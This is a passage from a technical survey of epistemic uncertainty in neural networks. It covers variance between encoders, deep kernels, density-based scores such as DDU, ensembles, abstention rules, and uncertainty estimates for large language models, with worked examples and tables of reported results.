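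where the outer average and variance are over the posterior distribution of encoders given the data. The within-encoder variance, E[Var(f(x) | e, D)], is the average of the variances that the individual encoders give. The between-encoder variance, Var(E[f(x) | e, D]), is the spread of their predictions. A deep kernel gives the variance for a single encoder, and a density fitted to one encoder's features can at best stand in for that same quantity. Both omit the between-encoder variance.

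For kernels with only a few settings, statisticians often include both terms. *Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Neural Networks for Discontinuous and Nonstationary Data* (2024) does this for its benchmark Gaussian process by drawing many kernel settings from their posterior and adding the average variance to the variance of the predictions. With a single best setting, there is only one prediction, so the second term is zero. *Bayesian Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Gaussian Processes* (2022) treats the settings as rival hypotheses and uses them to choose the next measurement. *Active Learning of Linear Embeddings for Gaussian Processes* (2013) extends the idea to a very simple encoder, a matrix that projects the inputs onto a few directions, and averages approximately over the plausible matrices. This averaging is much harder for a neural encoder, which may have millions of weights.

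### Two attributes that always agree

Suppose half the training objects are red squares with the label +1 and half are blue circles with the label −1. A colour encoder outputs +1 for red and −1 for blue, and a shape encoder outputs +1 for squares and −1 for circles. The two encoders give identical features for every training object, so the labels provide no evidence for one over the other. If each had a prior probability of one half, each still has a posterior probability of one half.

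The colour encoder gives a red circle the same feature as the red squares, so the last layer predicts +1 with a variance of 0.01. The shape encoder gives it the same feature as the blue circles, so the last layer predicts −1, also with a variance of 0.01. Each prediction is 1 away from their mean of zero, so the between-encoder variance is 1. Adding the within-encoder variance of 0.01 gives a total of 1.01. The variance under either encoder alone is about 1% of that total. Feature density can't be used to identify the red circle as unfamiliar either, because under each encoder it has the same density as half of the training objects.

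More data of the same kind leave the problem in place. The next table assumes a linear last layer with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, as in earlier examples:

| Training examples | Variance under either encoder | Between-encoder variance | Total variance for the red circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.826 | 0.917 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 |

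After a thousand examples, the total variance is practically the same as before training, but the variance under either encoder has fallen by a factor of ten thousand. The single-encoder variance therefore understates the uncertainty and shrinks too fast. This uncertainty would be easy to remove. After ten examples, labelling one red circle +1 would make the colour encoder more than 60 million times as probable as the shape encoder. But someone who chose objects to label using a single encoder's variance or density would have no reason to pick the red circle.

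### Discarded information

A single encoder that kept both attributes could have been enough. The training features would be (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the red circle would be at (1, −1), where there are no training examples. A density estimate with a peak at each training location would be low there. With independent priors on the two weights and a total prior variance of 1, the posterior variance at the red circle would stay at 1 however many red squares and blue circles the model was trained on.

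But either attribute predicts the labels, so training need not preserve both. Losing one of them is a mild case of feature collapse and is distinct from uncertainty about the encoder. Averaging over encoders compensates for this only if they discard different information. If training always picks up colour first, a hundred networks will all fail to encode shape and will make the same prediction for the red circle.

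The same loss can occur in regression when the training data has a gap. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) examines Bayesian linear regression on trained features. With strong regularization, the functions that the features could express under the prior were all nearly the same in the gap, so the posterior variance there was too small. Without regularization, only some random starts led to features that could express varied functions. Maximizing the marginal likelihood was also unreliable.

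*Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) describes a remedy that trains several linear outputs on one shared encoder and encourages them to differ from one another, which forces the features to support varied functions. The method then discards these outputs and performs Bayesian linear regression on the features. It needs only one encoder and restores some of the missing within-encoder variance, but the between-encoder variance is still absent.

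### Using the labels twice

Using the same labels to select the features and update the last layer causes another error, because the update treats the features as if they were fixed in advance. Suppose there are 100 labels of pure noise with variance 1, and 1,000 candidate features whose values are +1 or −1 at random. With a prior variance of 1, the posterior standard deviation of any one feature's weight is 0.0995. The true weights are all zero, but the best-fitting candidate will typically have an estimated weight with a magnitude of about 0.34, which is 3.4 standard deviations from zero. For a feature chosen in advance, an estimate that far from zero would occur about once in 1,500 datasets. The variance formula gives 0.0995² in both cases because it doesn't account for selecting the feature from 1,000 candidates.

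Exact Bayesian inference also uses the labels both to weight the encoders and to update the last layer under each one. This is consistent as long as the average includes every encoder. The error comes from keeping only the encoder with the highest weight and reporting the variance under it as the total uncertainty.

Choosing the features with the labels also makes the posterior variance depend on the labels, unlike in a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. Take 100 training objects, of which 90 are red and 10 are blue, with squares and circles equally common in each colour. If the labels follow shape, training may keep only shape, and a blue square then shares its feature with 50 examples. With the bin formula and the settings used before, its variance is 1/501, or 0.0020. If the labels follow colour, training may keep only colour, and the blue square then shares its feature with 10 examples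 and has a variance of 1/101, or 0.0099. The inputs are the same in both cases, but when the labels follow colour, the variance is about five times as large and the feature density is a fifth as large.

The guarantee that no observation can raise a Gaussian process's variance is also lost. New labels that make training switch from shape to colour would raise the variance at the blue square. Experimenters also can't use the variance formula to plan all the measurements in advance, because the results may change the kernel.

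### Sampling the encoder's weights

The most direct fix is to sample many encoders from their posterior and apply the law of total variance. This restores the between-encoder variance, and because it doesn't select a single encoder, it also addresses the double use of the labels. Ober and colleagues did this for deep kernels with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows gradients of the marginal likelihood through the space of weights and samples regions in proportion to their posterior probability. On the 200-point problem that the ordinary deep kernel had overfitted, this method did not overfit. Its uncertainty was small near the data and even wider beyond them than a standard Gaussian process's. It also did not overfit a smaller sample of the same data.

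Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs gradients over the entire training set, which is too slow for large image collections. For these, Ober and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to ordinary minibatch training steps. It costs little extra to train, but someone has to store many sets of weights and run them all for each prediction. The table compares the results with those of a pretrained deep kernel that has a single encoder:

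| Task and measure | Deep kernel, one encoder | Deep kernel, sampled encoders | Ordinary network, sampled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age from photographs, typical error (rescaled) | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Age from photographs, test log-likelihood | −4.74 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 79% | 78% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, test log-likelihood | −1.13 | −1.11 | −1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

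The typical error on ages also fell by more than half, so better predictions explain at least part of the large gain there. On CIFAR-10, sampling the encoders made little difference. Plausible encoders probably agree about most ordinary test images, so these measures are not a good test of what happens at an input like the red circle.

Dropout in the encoder is an approximation that takes less compute. Ober and colleagues cite earlier work in which it improved the calibration of deep kernels. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that it did not improve uncertainty estimates in small encoders with two layers of 32 units. The paper suggests that its inducing points may already have prevented overconfidence.

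### Small changes to every layer

Another approach keeps one trained network but measures how its output would change if all of its weights moved slightly. It uses the gradient of the output with respect to every weight as a long feature vector for Bayesian linear regression. The part of the gradient for the last layer's weights is the usual feature vector.

A tiny network shows what the rest of the gradient can add. Let c and s be the colour and shape of an object, each +1 or −1, and let the network be f = u(w₁c + w₂s). Suppose training ended with u = w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the encoder keeps only colour. The last-layer feature is then c, while the full gradient is (c, c, s). With ten examples, a prior variance of 1 for each weight and a noise variance of 0.1, both methods give a variance of about 0.01 for a red square. For the red circle, the last layer alone gives 0.0099, but the full gradient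 gives 2.67, out of a prior variance of 3, because a small change in w₂ would alter the prediction and the data have not ruled out such a change.

The full calculation is impractical for large networks and datasets. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) approximate it in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, with roughly as much computation as a last-layer method. They fit a matrix A that predicts the earlier layers' gradients from the last-layer features. This has the same effect as widening the prior covariance of the last-layer weights from I to I + AᵀA, so they prove that the variance is never lower than the standard last-layer variance. They also report better calibration than standard Bayesian last layers. But the corrected variance still depends on an input only through its last-layer features, so the method can't recover information that the encoder discarded,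 and a red circle and a red square still get the same variance.

Researchers disagree about whether the earlier layers matter in practice. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, compared the two kinds of linear approximation in regression, classification and language tasks and found that the last layer alone performed about as well as the whole network. Their theory covers randomly initialized networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of examples. In that theory, the full approximation is better only when the examples far outnumber the units in a layer, and in their experiments that advantage disappeared after training. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves.

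That conclusion goes further than the comparison supports, because both approximations stay close to one trained network and leave out distant encoders that fit the data equally well. Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from a 2020 experiment by Brosse and colleagues. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues cite it as showing that last-layer methods perform comparably to fully Bayesian networks, whereas *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that last-layer dropout recovered only part of the benefit of full dropout or an ensemble.

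### Ensembles of natural posterior networks

Charpentier and colleagues extended their *Natural Posterior Network* to an ensemble whose members each have their own encoder and flow. If member k has evidence n_k and average pseudo-observation χ_k, the combined posterior has

n_post = n₀ + Σ n_k and χ_post = (n₀χ₀ + Σ n_kχ_k) / (n₀ + Σ n_k).

Disagreement between members therefore changes the mean but does not reduce the total evidence. Suppose two members in a two-class problem each have evidence of 99, one entirely for the first class and the other entirely for the second. The combined prediction is one half, as it should be, and the posterior variance is 0.25/201, or 0.0012. Applying the law of total variance to the two separate members gives 0.24. In the ensemble, nearly all of the variance between encoders appears as label noise.

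Adding the evidence from five identical ensemble members trained on the same data counts that evidence five times. Adding would be right if each member had learned from different data.

The ensembles did improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs. These are areas under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100, for the epistemic scores:

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | One Natural Posterior Network | Ensemble of them | Ordinary ensemble |
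|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless Drive, two classes left out | 79.5 | 83.7 | 32.6 |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 77.8 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces | 76.9 | 82.1 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-10 and images with unscaled pixel values | 94.9 | 98.9 | 89.2 |

If the score is the total evidence, which ignores disagreement, the gains must come from averaging out errors in the individual densities. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 87.9% to 89.2%. But on Kin8nm, a regression dataset about a robot arm, the calibration error rose from 2.0 to 5.5 while the prediction error stayed the same. Counting the same evidence several times could cause this, though the experiment did not isolate the reason. The method requires training and running every member.

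### Distilling a bootstrap ensemble

Shen and colleagues argue that the uncertainty of evidential networks is flat because it omits uncertainty about the model. Their bootstrap distillation restores model uncertainty by training a set of classifiers, each on a different random subset of the data. Each classifier has its own encoder, so the spread of their predictions includes variance between encoders. A single network is then trained to output Dirichlet distributions that maximize the likelihood of the classifiers' predictions. Training takes a lot of compute, but each new prediction needs only one network.

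Distillation had a modest effect on detection when CIFAR-10, the easier dataset, was the familiar data. Using mutual information, the distilled network detected house numbers with an AUROC of 97.2, against 97.5 for Belief Matching, the evidential method without a density. For TinyImageNet, the scores were 89.6 and 87.4. Distilled methods had a clearer advantage when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data, and using more classifiers helped most there. The stronger evidence for the method is that its uncertainty fell as the training set grew.

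The distilled network learns from the classifiers' predictions on the training inputs, so it can miss the disagreement that matters most. In the colour-and-shape example, the classifiers all agree about red squares and blue circles but disagree about red circles. A network trained to reproduce their predictions on only the red squares and blue circles would learn only that they agree. Keeping the original classifiers, or distilling on a wider range of unlabelled inputs, would avoid this problem.

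### Freezing the features beforehand

If the encoder is trained on other data and then frozen, the task's labels update only the last layer, so they are no longer used twice. With a fixed kernel and noise variance, the posterior variance is again independent of the labels, and the earlier results for fixed features apply. The encoder may also keep more information if its original task required it. For example, a network trained to recognize many kinds of objects would probably keep both colour and shape. Freezing the encoder takes little compute, but the posterior variance still omits the variance between encoders, because there is only one encoder.

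Wang, Kawasaki and colleagues (2024) tried both approaches on a cubic curve in *Multivariate Bayesian Last Layer for Regression*. When they trained the features and the Bayesian last layer together on 1,000 examples, the epistemic uncertainty was too small outside the range of the data. They then took a network trained separately on the same curve, froze its earlier layers and fitted a small new network with a Bayesian last layer to 200 examples. This time, the epistemic uncertainty outside the data was much more prominent. However, the second model also had fewer examples and a different training method, so freezing may not be the main reason.

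Ober and colleagues' frozen networks are a different case, because the encoder had already learned from the same labels. Freezing it only stops the marginal likelihood from changing the features further. On 5,000 handwritten digits, the frozen encoder still gave slightly better test accuracy than an ordinary network, whereas a deep kernel overfitted when its encoder continued to train.

*Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) learns a deep kernel in advance and applies it to recordings of neurons. With 1,400 observations, the epistemic interval of a standard Gaussian process almost vanished near the data, but the interval from the learned kernel still covered a large share of the observations. The learned kernel also gave a better predictive likelihood. The wider interval alone is not evidence of accuracy, since epistemic uncertainty should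 shrink where observations are plentiful.

### What a full posterior still misses

Even an exact posterior over encoders covers only the models that its prior allows. Suppose the true label depends on shape, but every encoder in the model class keeps colour and cannot represent shape. For a red circle, the model predicts +1 with a variance of 0.01. The correct value is −1, so the squared error is 4, and the prediction is 20 standard deviations from the truth. Averaging over all the allowed encoders does not help, because none of them can represent shape.

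Jiménez and colleagues call this part of epistemic uncertainty "model uncertainty", or bias. They divide it into approximation error, which occurs when no model in the class is right, and estimation bias, which occurs when the class contains the truth but regularization and limited data lead training away from it. Bias also inflates the estimated noise, as it did on their oscillating curve. If a model's predictions are off by 0.5 in a region where the noise variance is 0.01, the model will tend to estimate the noise variance as 0.26.

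Jiménez and colleagues also show that common methods miss part of the variance. Predictions vary with the particular training examples and with random choices in training, such as the starting weights. An ensemble trained on one dataset measures only the variation from random choices. To estimate both, they drew 20 new datasets from a synthetic problem and trained 10 networks on each. An ordinary ensemble of ten gave a smaller variance than this reference, as did bootstrap ensembles, which resample the training data.

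They recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds in safety-critical uses, and checking for bias with held-out data or expert knowledge. Treating the estimates as lower bounds is a precaution, not a proven result, since a model with too broad a prior can overstate its error. Held-out data can reveal the bias only if they include the cases missing from training. If they come from the same source as the training objects, they contain no red circles, and a model that ignores shape will pass the test.

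## How density scores behave in trained networks

A density fitted to one network's features leaves out uncertainty about the encoder, but it often separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones about as well as an ensemble does. The best-known method of this kind, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) by Mukhoti and colleagues, uses low feature density as a proxy for high epistemic uncertainty.

DDU starts with a classifier that has residual connections and spectral normalization, the same precautions against feature collapse that SNGP and DUE take. After training, a single pass through the training set gives the mean and covariance matrix of the features in each class, which define one Gaussian per class. The density at features z is

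q(z) = Σ q(z | y) q(y),

where q(z | y) is the Gaussian for class y and q(y) is that class's share of the training examples. A low density means high epistemic uncertainty, and the user should then distrust the predicted class probabilities. If the density is high, the entropy of those probabilities measures the aleatoric uncertainty. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same.

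### Separate models for the two kinds of uncertainty

The Gaussians could also classify the input by Bayes' rule, which would make the classifier's last layer unnecessary. Mukhoti and colleagues keep the last layer because of what they call objective mismatch. Good class probabilities require a high log p(y | z), and a good density estimate requires a high log q(z). In general, a mixture with one Gaussian per class can't maximize both. (Posterior Network does use one set of densities for both purposes, while Natural Posterior Network separates them, as DDU does.)

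With hundreds of features, the log densities of two classes can easily differ by 20. This makes one class 485 million times as probable as the other if the two are equally common, so the Gaussians tend to be overconfident about which class an input belongs to. On CIFAR-10, they classified almost as accurately as the last layer (95.9% against 96.0%), but their calibration error was higher (4.1% against 2.2%).

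Using the class entropy for both kinds of uncertainty fails for a different reason. Suppose an ensemble gives two inputs an average probability of 0.5 for each of two classes. At an ambiguous input, every member predicts 0.5, so each member's entropy is 0.69. At an unfamiliar input, half the members predict 0.99 for the first class and the others predict 0.01, so each member's entropy is only 0.06. Anyone who had trained only one of these networks would conclude that the unfamiliar input was the less uncertain one. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two inputs have the same total entropy under the ensemble, some members must have lower entropy at the input where the members disagree more.

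An experiment on Dirty-MNIST demonstrated the problem. The dataset contains equal numbers of ordinary handwritten digits and ambiguous ones that blend two digits, and the unfamiliar images were pictures of clothing. Class entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84 with all three networks. Feature density had an AUROC of 0.71 with LeNet (a small, old design), 0.89 with VGG-16, and 0.999 with a ResNet-18 that had spectral normalization. Density was a much better score than entropy here, but only with a suitable feature map.

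### Density and disagreement on growing training sets

Mukhoti and colleagues also compared feature density with a more Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty, the mutual information of an ensemble. They trained ResNet-18 networks and an ensemble of five on growing subsets of Dirty-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table shows averages over a fixed test set.

| Training images | Class entropy | Log feature density | Ensemble's mutual information |
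|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-MNIST, 1,200 | 0.74 | −2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.048 |
| Dirty-MNIST, 2,400 | 0.66 | −7.9 × 10¹³ | 0.045 |
| Dirty-MNIST, 12,000 | 0.83 | −1,279 | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 0.32 | −1,715 | 0.457 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 0.23 | −1,290 | 0.225 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 0.27 | −325 | 0.048 |

On both datasets, density rose and mutual information fell at each step, while class entropy had no consistent trend. The correlation between negative log density and mutual information was 0.81 on Dirty-MNIST and 0.96 on CIFAR-10. The correlation between class entropy and mutual information was −0.80 on Dirty-MNIST and 0.57 on CIFAR-10.

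The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Each can be reproduced from the three averages in the table, so it is a correlation across three training-set sizes, not across images. Both measures put the training sets in the same order, but they could still disagree about which test images are unfamiliar.

The values of the two measures don't match either. On CIFAR-10, the first doubling of the data halved the mutual information but reduced the negative log density by only a quarter. From the smallest subset to the largest, the mutual information fell by a factor of 9.5, almost in proportion to the number of images, while the typical density rose by a factor of about 10⁶⁰⁴. If a posterior network used the final density unchanged, its evidence for a typical test image would be about 10⁻¹³⁶ observations.

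On Dirty-MNIST, the log density is enormous in magnitude until the training set reaches 12,000 images. This is probably an artefact of the fit. The smallest subset has about 120 images per class, too few to estimate a covariance matrix for ResNet-18's 512 features, so the fitted variance is nearly zero in many directions. A test image that differs slightly from the training images in one of those directions gets an extremely low density.

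Mutual information is only an approximate reference, because five networks are a small sample of the plausible ones. The experiment therefore does not test whether density gives the exact posterior variance.

### How fast other measures shrink

The nearly proportional fall in mutual information on CIFAR-10 is not a general rule. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, measured how several estimates of epistemic uncertainty changed with the number of training examples N. They used dropout, ensembles of five and ten networks, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples weights from an approximate posterior. In most of their image experiments, the average mutual information fell as a power of N on both ordinary and corrupted test images.

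In theory, epistemic uncertainty falls as 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, if the data can determine the model's parameters uniquely. Rosso and colleagues confirmed that a linear approximation to a network approaches this rate. For the networks themselves, the power of N depended on the architecture, the method and the training settings in ways they could not predict. With dropout and sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer that favours flat regions of the loss, epistemic uncertainty even rose as they added data.

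Some of these power laws cover only a narrow range of N. For several networks, the smallest subset was a quarter of the training set, and many slowly falling curves look like a power law over a fourfold range. The experiments are still good evidence against assuming a rate of 1/N. If uncertainty falls as N^(−½), a hundred times as much data reduces it tenfold, whereas a rate of 1/N would reduce it a hundredfold. Someone who converted a density into a count and used one over the count as the variance would then understate the uncertainty by a factor of ten, even if the conversion had been exact for the smaller dataset.

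The method used to estimate epistemic uncertainty can also change how it varies with model size. On CIFAR-10, it grew with the size of a ResNet under a variational method, but not under dropout. A density score that matched one of these estimates would not match the other.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Most evidence for density scores comes from detecting unfamiliar images. Mukhoti and colleagues averaged 25 runs of a Wide ResNet for each method and dataset. The table gives AUROCs:

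| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Class entropy, one network | SNGP | DDU's density | Mutual information, five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 0.944 | 0.940 | 0.979 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.911 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-100 and house numbers | 0.774 | 0.857 | 0.875 | 0.770 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | 0.815 | 0.789 | 0.831 | 0.828 |

With a single network, DDU matched or beat the ensemble's mutual information in every row. It also beat SNGP, which has the same kind of feature map but a Gaussian process output, so the more complicated output layer gave no advantage. SNGP's score was the predictive entropy, not the posterior variance. On ImageNet, the unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-O, a difficult set of photographs outside the training classes. With a ResNet-50, density had an AUROC of 0.594, compared with 0.555 for the mutual information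 of three networks and 0.507 for class entropy, all too low to rely on.

The choice of density model also matters, because two reasonable density estimates on the same architecture can rank images quite differently. The older Mahalanobis method gives all classes the same covariance matrix. In Mukhoti and colleagues' comparison, this method raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against house numbers from 0.875 to 0.925, but lowered it for CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet from 0.831 to 0.689.

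Active learning requires a useful ranking of the candidate images. Starting with 20 labelled digits, Mukhoti and colleagues repeatedly added the five images with the highest uncertainty and retrained the network. DDU reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels, compared with 155 for an ensemble's mutual information and 245 for class entropy. They then made ambiguous digits sixty times as common as clear ones among the candidates. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while selection by class entropy never exceeded about 50%.

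*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, an independent comparison of 18 methods on ImageNet, was much less favourable. All the methods started from a pretrained ResNet-50. The unfamiliar images were ordinary test images corrupted enough to reduce accuracy by 27%. DDU had the lowest AUROC, at 0.675. The Mahalanobis method had the highest, but it was the only one tuned on corruptions of this severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

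The tasks differ, which may explain part of the conflict. A network that recognizes the dog in a blurred photograph may give the image features close to those of other dog images. But DDU did well at detecting corrupted CIFAR-10 images in its original paper, so the difference in tasks can't fully explain the conflict. The pretrained backbone may also have limited how much spectral normalization could shape the features. In general, results on small images are a poor guide to results on ImageNet. On nine of the benchmark's thirteen tasks, the methods' rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less.

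The benchmark also casts doubt on mutual information as a reference for density. For all twelve methods that output a distribution over predictions, the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the uncertainty had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 on ImageNet. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in the training set, but the researchers estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. The Mahalanobis score, by contrast, was nearly uncorrelated with how much human annotators disagreed about an image's label, as a purely epistemic measure should be.

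### Testing order and testing value

An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If two familiar images have variances of 0.01 and 0.02 and two unfamiliar ones have 0.1 and 0.5, the AUROC is 1. It stays 1 if every variance is a thousand times too large, or if the two familiar images swap values. The AUROC therefore doesn't measure the size of the uncertainty or the order within each group. Density can have good AUROCs, and DUE's variance good referral results, even if the values are badly wrong.

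*Density-Regression* (2024) compares methods by the negative log-likelihood of the true labels, which depends on the size of the predicted uncertainty and is high when the errors are large compared with the predicted variance. On unfamiliar data, it was 17.1 for Natural Posterior Network, 11.8 for a single ordinary network, 4.5 for an ensemble and 4.5 for the paper's own density-based method. Natural Posterior Network's poor score shows that using a feature density does not guarantee variances of a suitable size. Its typical error was also somewhat larger than the others' (0.40, against 0.34 to 0.36), which explains a little of the poor score.

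A more direct test compares epistemic uncertainty with the accuracy gained by adding data. *The Evaluation and Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), from Sandia National Laboratories, defines epistemic uncertainty at an input as the best possible classifier's accuracy there minus the current classifier's. The researchers removed examples from dense regions of a dataset, trained one Gaussian process classifier without them and another with most of them restored, and measured the gain in accuracy on held-out examples from those regions.

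The experiment tested two scores from the first classifier, its mutual information and its entropy. The test examples were grouped into twenty intervals by score, and the difference between the score and the actual gain was averaged to measure how closely the two matched. An increasing function that converts scores into gains was also learned by repeating the removal procedure within the training data.

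| Data and score | Rank correlation with gain | Error in value | Error after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English letters, mutual information | 0.088 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| English letters, entropy | 0.108 | 0.41 | 0.010 |
| Japanese characters, mutual information | 0.065 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Japanese characters, entropy | 0.101 | 0.33 | 0.004 |

Entropy ranked the examples slightly better than mutual information. Its values were wrong by 0.33 to 0.41 before conversion, but more accurate than those of mutual information afterward. The correlations are low partly because the gain on a single example can only be −1, 0 or 1, and more data leaves most predictions unchanged.

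One could convert feature density into an expected gain in the same way, but the conversion would probably need refitting as data accumulate, because the available gain shrinks while a good density estimate hardly changes. A posterior variance would fall without refitting, and at the right rate if the model is correct.

### Variance as the cost of predicting now

Under squared loss, the posterior variance v(x) is the extra loss one should expect from predicting now instead of first learning the function. Suppose a model predicts the posterior mean m at an input x where the true function value is f and the noise variance is s². Its expected squared error is (m − f)² + s². Someone who knew the function would predict f and have an expected squared error of s². The difference, (m − f)², is called the regret, and its average over the posterior distribution of f is v(x).

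In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) study when a model should abstain from predicting. They assign a fixed penalty δ to abstaining and prove that the best rule, on average over the prior and the data, is to abstain only when the expected regret exceeds δ. For example, if a model predicts distances in metres and the penalty equals 0.25 square metres of extra squared error, it should abstain when its posterior standard deviation exceeds half a metre. The noise variance does not affect the rule, because even a perfect model would have that error. A user who wants to avoid large errors, whatever their cause, should use the predictive variance v(x) + s² instead.

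DDU's suggested cut-off treats an input as unfamiliar if its density is lower than that of 99% of the training images. This cut-off doesn't depend on expected regret, so, like the percentile thresholds described earlier, it rejects about the same share of familiar inputs even if that regret has fallen well below the cost of abstaining.

However, the regret depends on the loss, so posterior variance is the right measure of it for squared loss but not for every decision. For an untossed coin, with every probability of heads equally likely, the regret is 0.083 under squared loss, which is the posterior variance, and 0.193 under cross-entropy, which is the mutual information. If the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, the regret is 0.25, because someone who knew the probability of heads would guess correctly 75% of the time on average instead of 50%. If the probability of heads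 is either 0.6 or 0.9, the variance is positive but the regret for guessing is zero, because heads is the better guess in both cases.

Franc and Paplham tested their rule on cubic curves drawn from the model's own prior, with noise that increased from left to right. They compared abstaining by epistemic uncertainty, by total uncertainty and by estimated noise alone. Across 3,000 trials, the epistemic rule had the lowest average regret on accepted inputs at every training-set size. Total uncertainty did almost as well when there was little data, because most of it was epistemic, but became no better than noise alone as the data increased.

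This experiment also tests only how the scores rank inputs, because its measure averages over every possible threshold. The support for the threshold's value comes from the proof, which assumes that the prior is right. If the prior is wrong, the variance can understate the regret, as in the earlier example where a Gaussian process with too long a length scale understated its squared error by half.

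### Large language models

Density scores for language models use the hidden states, the vectors that a network computes for each piece of text. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the basic score as

U(x) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states for a set of training texts. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. By the Gaussian identity for linear regression, it also determines the posterior variance of a linear model with an intercept and no prior, fitted to those same hidden states.

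A popular variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a broad collection of web text, so that generally unusual text does not automatically count as unfamiliar for the task. The result can be negative, so it is no longer a variance. The score also depends on the layer. Earlier work on translation and summarization used the last layers, but the middle layers may suit today's text generators better.

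*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compares scores for predicting false statements, including both distances. It averages the hidden states over the generated answer and fits the density to each task's training examples. A low density therefore means that the answer is unlike those examples, although the model may have seen thousands of similar texts in pretraining. The comparison also includes a method that converts a density score and a probability-based score to ranks before combining them, which discards the original values.

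Evaluations of language models often use rankings too. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) bounds epistemic uncertainty in terms of the distance between a model's hidden states and those of an ideal model. It uses a small number of labelled examples to extract a few features that estimate this distance, then tests how well they rank answers by correctness. The best single feature differed between datasets, and combining the features gave steadier results. But answers can also be wrong because the question is ambiguous, so predicting correctness does not test epistemic uncertainty alone.

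More fine-tuning data may hardly change a pretrained model's measured uncertainty. Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a small language model, on data subsets of different sizes and approximated the posterior over the fine-tuned weights. The uncertainty was the same for every subset. They suggest that there was too little fine-tuning data to matter after such extensive pretraining.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured disagreement between separately trained models by how much the loss falls when an ensemble pools its members' predictions. Suppose the members have an average loss of 0.60, the pooled prediction has a loss of 0.56, and the irreducible loss is 0.32. Disagreement then accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.28 by which a perfect model would lower the average loss. The members share the other 0.24 of error, so their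 disagreement does not reveal it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that the power laws Rosso's group found describe only the part of epistemic uncertainty that disagreement reveals.

In families of public models, making the models ten times larger reduced disagreement by about a quarter to a third. In small models that the researchers trained themselves, disagreement changed little with more data once there were about 25 bytes of training text per parameter, whereas one divided by the number of training examples would have kept falling. The error that the models shared shrank faster with model size than their disagreement did, so disagreement reflected a growing share of the total error. Models that shared the early part of their training disagreed much less than models trained separately from the start, which suggests that methods that explore only parameter values near one trained model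 miss even more of the error than ensembles of separately trained models do.
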